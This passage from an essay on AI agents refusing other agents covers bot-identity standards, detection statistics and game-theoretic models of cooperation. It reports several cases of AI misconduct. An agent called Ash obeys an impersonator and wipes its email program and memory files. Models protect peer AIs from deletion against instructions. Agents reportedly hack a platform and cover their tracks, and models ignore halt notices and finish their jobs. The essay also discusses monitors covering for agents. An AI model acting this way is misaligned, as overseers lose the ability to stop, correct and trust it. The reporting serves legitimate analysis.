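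Agents can misjudge each other without an attacker's help. An agent called Ash wiped its own email program after a researcher, Natalie Shapira, asked it to delete a message containing a made-up password. An agent outside the laboratory then listed Ash among its "arrests" for stealing her credentials. Ash had stolen nothing, though it had behaved foolishly and its owner had to reinstall the program.

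These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and gave the agents more access than the makers of the underlying software recommend. The study does show that an agent needs a means of acting on its judgment. Under pressure from an angry researcher, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was "done responding", but it had no way to ignore incoming messages and kept replying.

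Models may also judge other AI systems too kindly. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between products, academic papers and films from short descriptions, and found that they tended to prefer the ones described by a language model. An agent with this bias might be more willing to deal with another agent than with a person who writes her own emails. Toback’s *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That* summarises *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), in which models protected other AI systems from deletion, defying human instructions.

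### Refusing a stranger and refusing to be stopped

Opponents think an agent should refuse only where its operator's rules tell it to, and should never refuse oversight or correction. The operator is responsible for what the agent does. If a shop's agent turns away a customer because her agent writes oddly, she will complain to the shop, which may not know why it happened.

The mistake may also happen in many places at once. A clerk's prejudice affects one shop, but if a thousand shops run agents on the same model, the model's prejudice works like a shared blocklist that nobody wrote, with no published rule and no way to appeal. One reason Anthropic gives for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgment is that its errors can repeat across conversations. Anthropic adds that Claude often knows little about the wider situation, may be unable to check a claim or consult a colleague,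 and can reach a harmful conclusion through a series of plausible steps.

Oversight is another problem for this view, because an agent with bad values would also make bad decisions about when to accept correction. Anthropic's argument on this point has four cases.

| | Accepts correction | Resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People lose a little when they wrongly overrule it | Things may go well, but only by luck |
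| Bad values | People can prevent the disaster | Possible catastrophe |

Nobody can yet verify whether a given model belongs in the first row or the second. Accepting correction does little harm in the first row and may prevent a catastrophe in the second, so a developer should want every model to accept it.

This argument seems right about agents that resist correction, but it's much weaker against agents that refuse to deal with strangers. If an agent declines to buy a pump, the firm can overrule it and buy the pump tomorrow, but it may be impossible to overrule an agent that refuses to stop. Anthropic treats the two kinds of refusal differently. Claude may act as a conscientious objector and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, even when Anthropic asks it to, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to prevent a legitimate pause.

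The distinction gets harder to apply when the overseer is itself an agent, as when a firm uses one agent to monitor another. The monitor asks intrusive questions and can end the other agent's work, as a hostile stranger might. An agent that may refuse suspicious counterparties might therefore refuse its monitor. Research on peer preservation points to the opposite danger, that a monitor might cover for the agent it is supposed to check. People already have reason to worry about agents that hide what they do. According to Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks.

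Telling agents to obey their overseers doesn't solve this, because agents are bad at recognising them. One researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both correctly refused to believe him, but they checked by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen. They would have rejected a real owner in that position too, whatever proof he offered. As Doug told the researcher, "You're offering authentication methods you control." Ash, by contrast, obeyed a stranger who changed his display name to match the owner's, opened a new private channel and told it to delete its own memory files.

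An owner should therefore be able to stop an agent without convincing it, by shutting down the machine it runs on or canceling the passwords and keys it uses. Monitors should likewise read the agent's logs directly, so they don't depend on its willingness to answer.

### A limited discretion

Much of the opposing view is compatible with letting agents refuse within limits. An agent could refuse more counterparties than its operator's rules require, but could never admit one that the rules exclude. Each refusal would cover only the agent's own exchange. The agent would report the refusal to its operator with a reason and a copy of the messages, and the operator could reverse it. The agent could not refuse its operator, its monitors or anyone else with authority to stop it.

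Under these limits, a wholesaler's agent that recognises the price-fixing proposal can decline it and tell an employee, so the firm learns about a crime it might otherwise have become involved in. Ash would also have done less damage, because it could have ignored the people on the planted list but not removed them from the server.

The secret tools are a harder case, because an agent will not use its discretion to refuse a neutrally worded offer if it sees nothing wrong with it. The operator needs a rule, for instance that the agent may not join any private arrangement with a counterparty until an employee approves it. Like the repair firm's spending limits, such a rule would hold even when the agent was fooled. It would also stop some harmless arrangements, but that seems reasonable when the alternative is to rely on the other side to admit that its scheme is unfair.

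Leaving can also do harm if the agent is partway through a task. Suppose the coffee-machine repair firm's agent has paid for a pump when the seller's agent becomes abusive. If the firm's agent just leaves, the firm loses its money. The agent should first confirm the delivery, cancel the order, or pass the exchange to an employee.

A model's biases remain a problem. Each of the thousand shops would see its own agent's refusals and might overlook a few odd ones. Only someone who compared reports from many shops would notice that the agents kept turning away the same kind of customer. The model's developer is probably best placed to do this, but it would need the shops to share their reports, and it would be looking for faults in its own product.

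The reports also take time to read. Suppose a shop's agent has 300 exchanges a day and an employee needs five minutes to review each refusal. If the agent refuses 2% of the exchanges, the reviews take half an hour. If it refuses 20%, they take five hours, and the employee will probably start approving refusals without reading them. A shop in that position should write rules for the most common reasons in the reports, so that the agent has fewer cases to judge.

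## Can a refusal be aimed at the right agent?

All four views assume that someone can tell agents apart. A shop that wants to refuse Muse has to recognise Muse, and a shared blocklist works only if the agents on it keep the same names. An agent that stops negotiating with a dishonest seller gains little if the seller can return an hour later under a new name. Even supporters of delegation, who would admit a customer's agent, need the shop to tell it apart from a thief's agent.

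### Robots.txt and terms of use

A rule in robots.txt identifies a visitor by its user agent string. In September 2026, Amazon used its file to ask 99 named visitors to stay off the whole site. Search Engine Journal found that three of them belong to Meta, which documents five crawlers. The other two, which build previews of shared links and support Meta's advertising, come under Amazon's general rule for visitors it has not named. They may read product pages but should avoid the basket, sign-in and account pages. Muse is not among the five. Meta has published no string for it, and it uses an ordinary browser, so Amazon could not name it in a rule. The general rule may not cover Muse either, because the robots.txt standard is for crawlers, and an agent that opens a page because its user asked is arguably not one.

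A name would not have helped much if Meta chose to ignore robots.txt. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) cites a 2025 index of 30 deployed agents, only six of which came with a statement that their crawlers respect the file. Robots.txt is also a poor way to tell an agent that it may, for example, compare prices but not place an order.

A shop's terms of use can ban unauthorised agents without naming them, so one clause covers Muse, Comet and any agent released later. The shop still has to detect when a customer breaks the clause. Amazon recognised Muse's users, since it showed them a page that other shoppers did not get, but it has not explained how. Other shops that copy the clause would still be unable to copy the block without Amazon's method of detection.

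### Asking an agent to leave

A site could instead put its request where a visiting agent will read it. Munirathinam wrote a standard notice, the Recuse Signal, which a server displays when somebody logs in. It states that the system is closed to automated visitors and asks any AI agent to disconnect and report the notice to its operator. The server doesn't have to work out whether a visitor is a person or an agent, since people can ignore the notice and an agent reveals itself by leaving.

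Munirathinam tested whether agents obey the notice. Each agent received a working login for a live server and a harmless job, finding out how full the disk was, so the notice was the only reason not to go ahead. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had five attempts each, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had two. All of them withdrew every time. Without the notice, the two OpenAI models finished the job every time. When Munirathinam added a line to the prompt saying that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four attempts out of five, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew.

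A larger experiment gave five models 20 attempts each. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 times. Together, these four withdrew in 66 of 80 attempts (82.5%). Llama-3.3-70B mostly produced garbled output, registered the notice in only three attempts and never withdrew.

Munirathinam also tried milder notices. A request to proceed slowly made no measurable difference to how many commands agents ran. When a notice only gave a warning, no agent mentioned the warning to its operator in 100 attempts. No agent withdrew after seeing a milder notice, so the models could tell a prohibition from advice but acted only on the prohibition.

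Stopping an agent that had already started was harder. Munirathinam gave the two OpenAI models a longer job, which was to check the server's health. After their first or second command, he sent a notice to halt. They carried on in all 40 attempts. When the notice appeared in the output of a command, they never mentioned it. When it appeared in the conversation itself, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 attempts.

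A program that watched for the notice and ended the agent's run stopped six models in all 120 attempts. When the models were left to decide for themselves on the same task, they stopped in 28 of 120 attempts, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini's. But only the person or company running the agent can install such a program, so a shop cannot count on an agent having one.

Most of these models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, though Claude Sonnet 5 was among the five that rarely stopped in the last test. The prompt that mentioned the owner's permission matters more for shopping, because a shopper who sends an agent to her own account has authorised it, and the agent's instructions will usually reflect that. GPT-4o's one withdrawal in five may therefore predict a shopping agent's response better than the 82.5% does, although Claude Code gave the server's notice more weight than the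 prompt.

A notice takes almost no effort to post and should turn away many well-behaved agents, but it won't stop an agent whose operator wants it to stay. Because a notice is only text, a seller could also hide a false one in a review on a competitor's page to send customers' agents away.

### Detecting agents from their traffic

An operator that cannot trust visitors to identify themselves honestly or follow its rules has to guess what they are from their behaviour. Detection software checks signals such as the browser a visitor reports, the address it connects from, and how fast it moves between pages. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes two cases from Cequence, which sells such software.

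In one week of October, bots trying stolen passwords in bulk made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace under the name of a popular AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and failed. The bots made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week. If the marketplace had refused the agent by name, it would have turned away the real agent's users for something they had not done.

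In the second case, by contrast, new traffic appeared on a telecoms carrier's sites the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. It looked like people using desktop browsers, and it signed in, passed the carrier's multi-factor checks and reviewed bills. A browser update exposed it as automated. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but this traffic switched almost completely in 48 hours, as it would if one company updated a fleet of cloud browsers. The carrier would not have had this clue if the operator had staggered its updates.

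The carrier let the agent continue under monitoring because it was doing nothing wrong. Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do in this way. It sells behavioural analysis, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the marketplace case supports it, because a visitor that only ever opens the sign-in page and always fails to sign in is an attacker whatever it calls itself. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) makes the related point that sites want some bots and don't want some humans, so knowing whether a visitor is a bot or a human is not enough to decide whether to admit it.

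### Errors when most agents are harmless

Even an accurate test will mostly block innocent agents if malicious ones are rare. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a shop and 1% of them are malicious. The shop's test catches 95% of the malicious agents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It blocks 95 of the 100 malicious agents and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so about 84% of the agents it blocks are innocent.

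If a share *p* of agents is malicious, and the test flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the others, then the share of blocked agents that are malicious is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *p* = 1%, *t* = 95% and *f* = 5%, that is 0.0095 / 0.059, or 16%. For half of the blocks to be correct, *f* would have to fall to just under 1%.

The shop may still be right to use the test. In the earlier example, it earns $5 on an ordinary order and loses $500 to a hijacked agent. If it admits all 10,000 agents, it earns $49,500 and loses $50,000. If it uses the test, it earns $47,025 from the 9,405 honest agents it admits and loses $2,500 to the five hijacked ones it misses, for a net gain of $44,525. Turning away 495 honest agents costs it only $2,475. If each of those agents would have saved its user $10 worth of time, the users lose another $4,950, which the shop has no reason to count.

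The shop can cut these errors by testing fewer agents. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits that Cequence collected in October, 85% were only reading pages or comparing products. If the shop's visitors behave the same way, 1,500 of its 10,000 agents try to sign in, book or buy. If all 100 malicious agents are among them, testing only those 1,500 still catches 95 malicious agents but wrongly flags 70 innocent ones instead of 495. The shop could also ask the customers of flagged agents to approve their orders by phone. This would take the 70 innocent customers a minute or two each, and the shop would keep their sales.

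### Signed requests

The password thieves borrowed another agent's name. If that agent had signed all its requests, the marketplace could have spotted the unsigned ones as fakes. Web Bot Auth is a method for signing requests in this way. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google describe it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The method works roughly as follows.

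1. The agent's operator generates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls, normally a standard location on its own domain.
2. With each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a few facts: the domain it is visiting, the web address that leads to its public key, the times at which the signature was made and will expire, and a fingerprint of the key.
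3. The site reads the address, fetches the public key and checks that it fits the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
4. If the signature passes, the site treats the web address as the agent's name. It can then admit that name, slow it down or block it.

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the message. As Meunier and Major state, it does not prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. It may not even prove that the agent sent this request. Agents are only required to sign the domain, so anyone who copies a signature can use it to request a different page or place an order on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can also sign the page's address, which limits what someone could do with a copied signature.

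Sites also can't require signatures from every visitor, because most browsers don't sign their requests. A site that blocked all unsigned traffic would lock out its human customers, as specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* warns. An agent blocked by its signed name can therefore stop signing and pass as a human visitor. This makes signatures more useful for admitting trusted agents than for keeping out untrusted ones.

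Agents can also misbehave after they are trusted. Cloudflare vets bots and agents for its customers and recommends by default that sites admit those it has verified. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (October 2026) announced a Cloudflare system that keeps checking whether verified bots obey robots.txt and requests to slow down.

Accounts of the standard's progress conflict, partly because the document moved. An IETF working group adopted the text as its own draft, dated 1 September 2026, while the version that Meunier and Major submitted as individuals appears on the IETF's site as expired and archived. The working group's draft is marked as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's status page for it gave no intended status in early September. In September, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the working group's charter page, still listed April 2026 as the due date for final review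 of finished specifications. Web Bot Auth was therefore an active draft and not yet a standard, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity already publish keys for it.

The charter leaves a larger gap for refusals between agents. It covers visits to websites meant for people and excludes interfaces that agents use to talk to each other. It also excludes identifying the person behind an agent and keeping a record of how particular agents behave. The wholesaler's agent that receives a price-fixing proposal would need another way to establish who sent it.

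### One agent with many users

Muse acts for many people, and a signature from Meta would look the same for all of them. Jin-Hee Lee explains in *The age of agents* that in Cloudflare's programme for signed agents, the company that hosts the agent's browser signs the requests, although users give the orders. If one Muse user in 10,000 were a thief, a shop that blocked Muse would shut out 9,999 honest people for every thief.

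On 5 November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential, proposed a remedy called Trusted Agent Delegation. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) introduces it. Its main example, retold in Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, is Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. When one client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, so the other three lose their assistant. If a purchase is disputed, the shop cannot prove which client approved it, because it dealt only with her.

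A site that distrusts a VPN, a service that hides a visitor's address, can block it and ask the visitor to switch it off. Cloudflare argues that this stops working once most visitors arrive through agents, as Rijo reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). The proposal would let a site ask for more information about the user when the risk is higher.

| Level | What the site receives | What it can refuse |
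|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No information about the user | The whole agent |
| Session | A label for one run of the agent | That run |
| Account | A lasting label for the user, from the agent's operator or a third party | That user on later visits |
| Unique | A credential that is the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | That person, whichever account she uses |

A shop might let an agent read product pages without asking for anything, but require an account label before the agent places an order. The shop would report abusive users to the agent's operator, which would have to act against them, much as email providers act on spam reports. Cloudflare plans to require evidence that operators act on abuse reports before it marks their agents as verified.

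This proposal addresses the shared-agent problem directly, but blocking by account relies on the agent's operator. If Meta issued a banned user a fresh label, the shop would see a new customer. Only a check by someone else would catch that. Tools for Humanity, which says World ID has more than 40 million users, would gain from such checks, and Cloudflare sells the controls that sites would use. Rijo notes that the coalition had not named its members, and the two companies gave no timetable. Cloudflare already had one part in early testing, a feature that lets a site act against a single account behind an agent without blocking the agent's other users.

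The proposal also wouldn't help with a refusal that has nothing to do with abuse. Amazon could know exactly which customer had sent Muse and still object that Muse skips its advertisements. Bryan Becker of Cloudflare says operators have a practical reason to admit agents that cooperate, because people will otherwise turn to agents that follow no rules.

### Cheap identities

A block works only while its target keeps the same name. Meunier and Major write that nothing stops an agent from dropping its web address and setting up another, and that their method is for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

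In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Microsoft researcher John Douceur examined whether computers on a network could confirm, without outside help, that the identities they dealt with belonged to separate machines. One test is to send every identity a puzzle at the same moment, hard enough to occupy a whole computer, so that one computer can't answer for two. But an attacker with fifty computers can still pass as fifty unrelated participants. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, one attacker can always pose as many participants except under unrealistic assumptions. No widely trusted authority yet vouches for the identities of agents on the open internet.

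In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), economist Eric Friedman and information scientist Paul Resnick studied how people might cooperate when anyone can freely take a new name. In their model, players meet strangers at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. If players trusted newcomers, a cheat could change names and be trusted again. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better. Letting people change names freely therefore leads to some distrust of strangers, even if the rules are otherwise fair.

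Suppose the forty shops sharing the wholesalers' blocklist block an agent after it has cost three of them $500 each. If the thief behind it keeps what the shops lose, he makes $1,500 from each web address the agent uses. A new address costs perhaps $10, so he can buy another after every block and gain $1,490 each time. Sharing reports reduces the shops' losses to each address, but it would stop the thief only if a new address cost more than he could make with it.

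Shops can make a new name cost more or earn less. A refundable deposit of $1,500 would remove the thief's profit and cost an honest maker only the interest, about $75 a year at 5%. Caps on what a stranger may do reduce what a name can earn. The coffee-machine repair firm limited unknown sellers to a first order of $200, so newcomers had to accept worse terms at first.

### What identity costs newcomers and privacy

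A student who builds an agent for her own use may not have $1,500 to put down. Friedman and Resnick saw the same problem with entry fees, which keep out honest people who have little to gain. Requirements other than money can also keep people out. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) objects that Cloudflare approves an agent only if its maker applies, meets its policy and shows enough traffic, and that it drops agents whose traffic goes quiet. A new agent has little traffic partly because sites have not approved it yet. Nemethi grants that the vetting keeps the approval valuable, and thinks that signatures are the right foundation.

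Some agents can pay for access instead of identifying themselves. In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets that let agents pay for what they access, with identity optional (Manic, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, 2026). This suits a publisher that wants a few cents for an article, but it doesn't protect a shop from a thief who would pay a few cents to reach an account worth $500.

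The unique level of Trusted Agent Delegation gives users the least privacy. If a shopper's agent presents the same credential to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a dating site, the three can combine what they know about her. Another Cloudflare project, Private Access Control Tokens, avoids this. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, a site that already knows a visitor is a person would issue her anonymous tokens, and her browser would show them to other sites as evidence that a human is involved. Those sites could not use the tokens to track her. But a site that cannot recognise a returning user cannot refuse her either, so the tokens would do little to help it keep a bad user blocked.

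Friedman and Resnick proposed a middle option, a free pseudonym that its holder can't replace. An intermediary would give each person one name per setting, using encryption so that even the intermediary couldn't tell whose name was whose. If each wholesaler were a separate setting, each could ban a thief permanently, and none could track an honest buyer's dealings with the others. But the wholesalers couldn't share a blocklist, because the thief would have a different name at each of the forty. Using one name for all forty would make a shared blocklist work, but it would also let the wholesalers pool their records of everything the repair firm buys.

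## Does the power to refuse make agents cooperate?

A shop that turns away a dishonest agent protects itself but doesn't make the agent any more honest. Many supporters of refusal expect that agents, or the people who build and send them, will behave better once bad behaviour loses them business. Economists have studied this idea for decades with a game called the prisoner's dilemma.

### The prisoner's dilemma with an outside option

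Suppose the agents of two repair firms agree to swap spare parts by post. Each can cooperate by sending the good part it promised, or defect by sending a faulty one. If both cooperate, each firm gains 3 points. If both defect, each gains 1, since even a faulty part is worth something as scrap. If only one cooperates, it gains nothing and the defector gains 5.

An agent that cares only about its own firm should defect. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent defects. Two such agents each earn 1 point when they could have earned 3.

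Now either agent can decline the swap. If one does, each firm gets its outside option, say 0.5 points for selling its part to a dealer. An agent that expects a faulty part should decline, because 0.5 is better than nothing.

Suppose agents in a large population meet at random, and half always cooperate while half always defect. If nobody can refuse, a cooperator earns 3 half the time and 0 the other half, averaging 1.5, while a defector averages 3. If cooperators recognise and refuse every defector, they earn 3 when they meet each other and 0.5 when they refuse, averaging 1.75. Defectors earn 0.5 when refused and 1 when they meet each other, averaging 0.75. Refusal therefore raises the cooperators' average by only 0.25 but lowers the defectors' by 2.25.

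The result depends on how many cooperators there are and how well they recognise defectors.

| Share of agents that cooperate | Cooperators and defectors earn, without refusal | Cooperators and defectors earn, if cooperators refuse every defector | Share of defectors that cooperators must recognise to come out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 and 1.40 | 0.75 and 0.95 | Impossible |
| 25% | 0.75 and 2.00 | 1.13 and 0.88 | 83% |
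| 50% | 1.50 and 3.00 | 1.75 and 0.75 | 60% |
| 90% | 2.70 and 4.60 | 2.75 and 0.55 | 46% |

If a share *x* of the population cooperates and refuses every defector, cooperators earn 0.5 + 2.5*x* and defectors earn 1 − 0.5*x*. The two are equal when *x* is one sixth. Below that, cooperators earn less because they mostly refuse others for half a point, while defectors mostly earn a full point from each other. Refusal therefore can't get cooperation started when only a few agents cooperate. It could if the outside option were worth more than 1 point, because defectors would then refuse each other too, and cooperators would earn more than defectors however few they were.

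In the last column, cooperators fail to recognise some defectors. If they recognise a share *q* of them and half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.5 + 0.25*q* and defectors earn 3 − 2.25*q*, so cooperators earn more only when *q* is above 60%.

Cooperators can also refuse each other by mistake. Suppose half the agents are cooperators who recognize every defector but mistake each other for defectors 20% of the time. Both sides have to accept a swap, so only 64% of swaps between cooperators go ahead. Cooperators then earn 1.30, less than the 1.50 they earned when nobody could refuse. They would earn the same 1.50 if the mistake rate were a little under 11%.

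If nobody changes their behaviour, refusal also lowers the average score in this population from 2.25 points to 1.25, because a refused swap yields 1 point between the two firms instead of 5. The share of cooperators would have to rise from a half to five sixths to bring the average back to 2.25, so refusal benefits the population as a whole only if it turns many defectors into cooperators.

### When people choose their AI

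Ao and Wu model people who respond to each other, and illustrate the model with the same four payoffs. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction, worth another 3 points, when both sides cooperate. Nobody can see which type they are facing, so with these numbers a conditional cooperator cooperates only if she thinks the other side is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, everybody defects.

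Each person then picks an AI agent to act for her. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one does whatever its user would want. Each side sees which kind the other has picked before anyone acts. Someone who picks the moral AI proves that she will cooperate, so a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI will cooperate too.

Suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators. The model then has one equilibrium, a situation in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. In it, 60% of the conditional cooperators use the moral AI, and some cooperation appears where there would have been none. But selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and cheat everyone who uses the moral one. They average 1.8 points, against 1.16 for conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu assume that the more successful type becomes more common over time. Conditional cooperators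 therefore dwindle to a sixth of the population, and by then nobody uses the moral AI. (This one sixth comes from a different formula from the one in the worked example. They match only because of the numbers chosen.)

In Proposition 5, Ao and Wu add a right to refuse. Once both sides have seen each other's AI, either can decline, and both then get the outside option without finding another partner. Ao and Wu prove that there is always an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses anyone who doesn't. Everyone then earns 3. A selfish person who switched to an unconstrained AI to cheat would be refused by everyone and get the outside option of 0.5, so she cooperates even though she is still selfish. This is the best theoretical case for the power to refuse.

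However, the bad equilibrium also survives when people can refuse. Suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators and anyone can refuse a match and get 0.5 points instead. About one in six users of the unconstrained AI is a conditional cooperator, who would cooperate with a moral AI. A conditional cooperator gets 6 points from mutual cooperation, counting her satisfaction, so a one-in-six chance of it is worth 1 point, more than she would get by refusing. She therefore accepts the match, as does everyone else, and selfish people continue to exploit her.

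A different bad equilibrium exists when conditional cooperators make up between a twelfth and a sixth of the population. In it, they all use the moral AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people deal with each other. If conditional cooperators are a tenth of the population, they earn 0.75 points and selfish people earn 0.95, as in the first row of the table. A better outside option doesn't get rid of bad equilibria either. With an outside option of 1.5, a bad equilibrium exists whenever conditional cooperators are more than a quarter of the population.

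The model does not determine which equilibrium a population will reach. If everybody uses a moral AI, a policy of refusing unconstrained AIs loses no trade, because there are none to refuse. If almost everybody uses an unconstrained AI, refusing them means giving up almost all trade, so nobody wants to go first. A marketplace that admitted only constrained agents could get all its members to switch at once, but a single shop could do this only if agents' makers could not do without it. This is an argument for shared rules that is separate from the one about pooling evidence.

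Selfish people also do at least as well as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium of the model. Refusal can therefore stop cooperative people from dying out, but it can't make them more common. Proposition 5 also assumes that everyone can see the other side's AI and that a moral AI never breaks its promise. Ao and Wu point out that an Agent Card does not certify any limits on an agent's behaviour. A dishonest firm could write on the card that its agent always cooperates.

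### Leaving after a bad deal

An agent needs information about a stranger to refuse it in advance, but needs only its own experience to leave a partner that has just cheated. Rudolf Schuessler (1989), in *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*, showed that the freedom to leave can support cooperation even when a cheat can move on to a new partner who doesn't know about the cheating.

A simplified version shows why. Half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. Partners who both cooperate stay together, while all other pairs split up and look for new partners at random. In the opening round, half of the cooperators meet each other and leave the pool of agents looking for partners. Over the next three rounds, the share of cooperators in the pool falls to a third, a quarter and a fifth, so defectors increasingly meet other defectors. Defectors' average earnings per round fall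 from 3 points to 2.33, 2 and 1.8, while cooperators' rise from 1.5 to 2, 2.25 and 2.4. By the sixth round, cooperators have earned more in total.

In *Rationality, Morality, and Exit* (1992), Viktor Vanberg and Roger Congleton used computer simulations to test a similar strategy, which never defects and leaves any partner that does. The strategy did well, and they concluded that such a morality can be in a person's own interest as long as she is free to leave.

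The power to refuse makes agents cooperate only if their relationships last, because defectors are still ahead in total after five rounds. A repair firm that buys parts every week meets this condition, but a traveller's agent that books one hotel room does not. The pool must also not keep filling up with honest newcomers, because a cheat can exploit them indefinitely. That could easily happen while millions of people are trying out their first agent.

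### Experiments with people

Economists have tested expulsion in experiments with real money. These typically use a public goods game, in which each member of a group gets some money every round and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters enlarge the pot and share it out equally. The group earns the most if everyone puts in everything, but each member earns the most by putting in nothing. Contributions usually start at around half of the money members receive and fall over later rounds.

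Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*, let groups of sixteen see what each member had contributed and vote on whom to expel. An expelled member moved to another group, where people had less money to invest. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what people had, well above those in groups without expulsion, and members earned more even after counting the losses from expulsions. The threat changed people's behaviour, which was the condition for refusal to be worthwhile in the worked example.

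In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis (2011) tested letting people choose their own partners. They recruited 785 people online and put them in networks of about twenty. Each round, a person could give up 50 points per neighbour to give every neighbour 100. Cooperation declined in networks whose links never changed and in networks whose links the experimenters reshuffled every round. In the remaining networks, the experimenters picked some pairs of people after each round, told one person in each pair what the other had done last time, and let that person make or break the link.

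When the experimenters picked 10% of the pairs, cooperation declined as it had in the fixed networks. When they picked 30%, it held steady, because people dropped defectors and linked up with cooperators often enough to make defecting a bad idea. So a right to refuse that people can seldom use may do nothing for cooperation. An operator that reviews its list of refused agents once a year is probably in this position.

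In both experiments, people had accurate information about what the others had done, and nobody could come back under a new name. The experiments guaranteed both conditions, which are the hardest for a shop on the open web to secure.

AI agents also may not respond to partners as people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with several open models. People cooperated in 56.1% of their decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models either cooperated a great deal in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. Phi, a small Microsoft model, cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones. Such agents might not cooperate more when they risk losing a partner.

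### Language models that see records but have to play

Several groups have run such games among language-model agents. But many of the tests that people might cite in favour of refusal gave agents information about each other's past behaviour without letting them refuse to play.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Each model was told to maximise its own points and paired with every other model, producing more than 50,000 decisions. Results were scaled so that 0% is what agents earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. With nothing added to the games, the models averaged 7%. All the newer models defected almost every time.

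Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in several ways:

- Agents changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done in its last three rounds. They reached 32%. When they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, they reached only 23%.
- Agents played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. They reached 59%.
- Agents could hand their move to a mediator that followed a public rule, such as cooperating only if the other side had also handed over its move. They reached 70%.
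- Agents could sign contracts that made one pay the other depending on what each did. They reached 80%.

Showing agents their partners' records helped least in CoopEval. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so they didn't reward a good record. An agent's only protection against a cheat was to defect in return, and its next partner would see that defection on its record. An option to decline might have fixed this, since a refusal need not look like cheating, but CoopEval didn't include one.

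The mediator comes closest to Ao and Wu's good equilibrium, because it lets an agent commit to cooperating with others that have made the same commitment and penalises those that have not. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the more successful models, the score with the mediator rose from 70% to 100%, while the score without any added rule fell from 7% to 2%. Competition between models can therefore strengthen or erode cooperation, depending on whether a rule protects it. Two weaker models, GPT-4o and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, were exceptions and often failed to hand over their move to the mediator even when doing so would have benefited them.

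Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, got better results from reputation with a system called ALIGN. Their main test was a donation game. In each round the experimenters paired agents at random and made one of them the donor, who could give up an amount *c* to give its partner a larger benefit *b*. Agents switched roles and partners in the next round. Donors could not choose their partners, and "ostracism" in the paper means withholding help.

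With ALIGN, the partner publishes a message to all agents about what the donor did, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. A donor that gives nothing saves *c* now but may lose *b* in the next round, when others have read the message. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable if γ ≥ *c*/*b*, where γ is the weight an agent puts on the next round compared with this one. If the donor gives up a fifth of what the partner gains, the next round has to count at least a fifth as much as the present one. Everyone defecting is also stable, as in Ao and Wu's model.

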